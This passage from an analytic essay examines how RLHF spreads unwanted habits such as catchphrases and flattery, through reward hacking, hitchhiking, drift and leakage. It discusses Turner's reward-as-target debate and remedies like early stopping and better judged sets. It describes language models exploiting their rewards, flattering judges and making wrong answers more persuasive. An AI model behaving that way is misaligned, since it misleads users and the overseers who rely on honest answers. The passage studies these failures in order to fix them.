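Random drift is the clearest case where the comparison fails, because it can spread a phrase that neither scores higher nor appeals more to judges. It is easy to confuse with regressional error, in which the reward model happens to score a phrase higher by chance and training then makes the phrase more common. A developer could distinguish the two by choosing which outputs to keep at random instead of by score, which would eliminate regressional error but not drift.

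Hitchhiking does involve a score, but not for the feature that spreads. The phrase "plot twist" can spread along with playfulness even if the reward model measures playfulness perfectly and playfulness is exactly what people want. In that case there is no gap between measure and target, and the phrase is a side effect of successful training. If the phrase does some harm that the reward model doesn't measure, it resembles the omitted features in Neth's model. But those features decline because they compete for resources, while the phrase spreads because it occurs alongside a rewarded feature.

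Causal Goodhart more closely describes the case where the reward model can detect the phrase but not the playfulness, so training spreads the phrase without making answers more playful. The proxy really is bad in this case, and a better reward model would fix the problem. In ordinary hitchhiking, a better reward model doesn't help unless it also penalises the phrase.

The goblin case also involved leakage, because a reward for one personality raised the use of creature words in answers where that reward didn't apply. Knowing that the same parameters produce all the answers lets us predict whether the habit will spread, fade or stay where it was. We could call the reward a proxy of a kind, since OpenAI wanted good answers everywhere and measured them in only one setting, but we couldn't make that prediction from this description.

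### Whether the policy pursues reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it is misleading to describe training in terms of maximising reward. He claims that a trained policy will probably not come to value reward above everything else, and that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action rather than stating how good an outcome is. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's routines for noticing and moving rubbish, but the robot need not have any interest in the button.

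Turner argues, against a common objection, that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that seek reward, because selection acts equally on anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about nothing else.

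*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection to Turner's essay from the writer Gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without learning a model of the world. These still include the algorithm Gao and colleagues used. Turner defends his position in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, against people who think it is contradicted by language models exploiting their rewards.

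We can resolve part of the dispute by separating what the training algorithm increases from what the trained policy aims at. Goodhart's law depends only on what the algorithm increases. The reweighting formula makes high-scoring outputs more likely whether or not the policy represents the score, so Turner's argument doesn't undermine the comparison within a round.

Whether a policy pursues reward or has a strengthened habit affects what to expect outside training. A policy with a strengthened habit might well mention goblins elsewhere, while one that pursued reward and could tell where it applied would have little reason to. The words did spread, but this is weak evidence for Turner's view, because a reward-seeking policy that couldn't tell the settings apart would also have used them outside training.

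### Selection without a goal

Picbreeder, a website from Kenneth Stanley's research group, ran a feedback loop with no target. Visitors picked the images they liked from a computer-generated set, and the site produced variations on those for the next round. They could also publish a result for other people to continue from. Stanley once started from an alien face that another user had bred. After more rounds of picking, the eyes had turned into wheels and the image had become a car, which he hadn't been trying to make.

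In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Brian Woolley and Stanley took images that people had found this way and made them explicit targets for the same algorithm, which failed to reproduce them. The images that led to the car didn't look like a car, so selecting for likeness would have eliminated them.

What interested Picbreeder's users differed from person to person and changed with each new image. So even if we say they were maximising interest, we can't use that measure to predict where the process will go. Picbreeder also shows that a feature nobody asked for isn't necessarily spurious, since unplanned results were the attraction of the site.

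Poor choices do more harm in RLHF than they did on Picbreeder, where old images remained available and a dull branch did not harm other users. A chatbot's developers usually merge everyone's choices into one policy, so a habit that appeals to some judges reaches every user.

### When human judgement is the target

If a developer's stated aim is simply to produce answers people prefer, judges' choices are no longer a proxy for that aim, and any trait those choices reinforce, even flattery, cannot be spurious.

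The definition of a spurious feature avoids this by appealing to informed judgement on reflection. In practice, that could mean giving judges the relevant facts and enough time, pointing out the feature, telling them how common it has become, and asking whether they still think it makes the answer better. Judges need to know how common the feature is because they can't assess the whole policy by comparing two answers. Someone who reads 20 answers a day would see "plot twist" about once every two and a half days if it appeared in 2% of answers, and about 18 times a day if it appeared in 89%. They could enjoy it each time and still not want the policy that uses it in 89% of answers.

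Philosophers have debated a similar standard for what is good for a person. Peter Railton proposed in *Facts and Values* (1986) that it is what the person would want themselves to want if they were fully informed and reasoning without error. Connie Rosati objected in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that having that much information might change someone so much that it's unclear why their opinion should have authority over the actual person. A reader who likes a catchphrase for no reason could raise a similar objection to experts judging it on their behalf.

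Reflection may also fail to give one answer. Two people with the same facts can disagree about whether warmth is worth an extra paragraph, and one person's conclusion may depend on which considerations they heard first. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that the same behaviour can come from sound reasoning about one set of preferences or faulty reasoning about another, so we can't tell from a judge's choices alone which were mistakes.

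These objections are strongest for matters of taste, where developers may have to accept that no fact beyond users' preferences determines which answer is better, and let users choose. They are weaker when an answer endorses a false belief or a robot only appears to hold an object. Judges who learn the truth in these cases will usually withdraw their approval, and developers can predict this without a complete theory of the judges' preferences.

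With this standard in place, Goodhart's law applies again. It predicts that features that please people at a glance but not after checking will rise fastest, especially where checking is difficult. Earlier experiments in which training made wrong answers more persuasive fit this prediction. The law would predict much less if critics could choose the standard afterwards to suit whichever feature they disliked.

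### Asking people again doesn't remove the proxy

Goodhart's law can apply to repeated RLHF even though developers keep asking people for new judgments, because approval is not the same thing as quality. Lambert notes that paid raters in a controlled setting stand in for the users of the finished product. Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between reward model and labels, which they measured, from the gap between labels and what people intend, which they didn't.

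The two gaps add up. Suppose the reward model gives flattery a premium of 0.5, the judges' choices imply 0.3, and informed judges would give it −0.2. The total error is 0.7. Refitting the reward model perfectly to the judges' choices lowers its premium to 0.3 and leaves an error of 0.5, which more data from the same judges will not remove.

A test by Bai and colleagues has the same limit. They split their human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained the policy on one model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This works well for catching errors that depend on which comparisons a model learned from. But a preference for flattery that was common among the crowdworkers would appear in both halves, so both scores would rise together.

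### Stopping earlier or changing the judged set

If quality has peaked within a round, the remedy is to stop earlier. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) likewise recommends balancing the proxy against closeness to a reference behaviour.

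In the example with detail and flattery, stopping earlier is a poor remedy. Quality is 3.0 when an answer has neither, rises to 5.5 with one unit of each, and falls to 2.1 where the loop settles, so stopping early gives at most 5.5. If the developer instead adds detailed answers without flattery to the judged set, the reward model can learn that only the detail helps, and quality can reach about 9.8.

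Neither remedy works against a steady bias in the judges. With resets, halving the number of rounds halves the effect of the bias on the log-odds, but also halves the effect of the judges' good preferences. A better judged set just lets the reward model learn the bias more accurately.

To choose a remedy, a developer could remove the feature from current answers that contain it, then have the reward model, the ordinary judges and an informed panel assess both versions.

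| Reward model | Ordinary judges | Informed panel | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the feature | Against | Against | The reward model is wrong | Stop earlier, and refit on pairs like these |
| Favours it | Favour it | Against | Approval is a poor proxy | Give judges more time and facts, or penalise the feature |
| Indifferent | Indifferent | Against | Hitchhiking, drift or leakage | Penalise the feature, keep more outputs, or check reused data |
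| Against | Against | Against | The policy has stopped producing alternatives | Restart from an earlier policy, or add answers without the feature |

The results describe only the current reward model and judges, so they do not rule out that a feature spread under an earlier reward model that favoured it. The developer could check this with saved copies of old reward models. The judges' earlier opinions are harder to recover, unless someone kept their verdicts on similar pairs.
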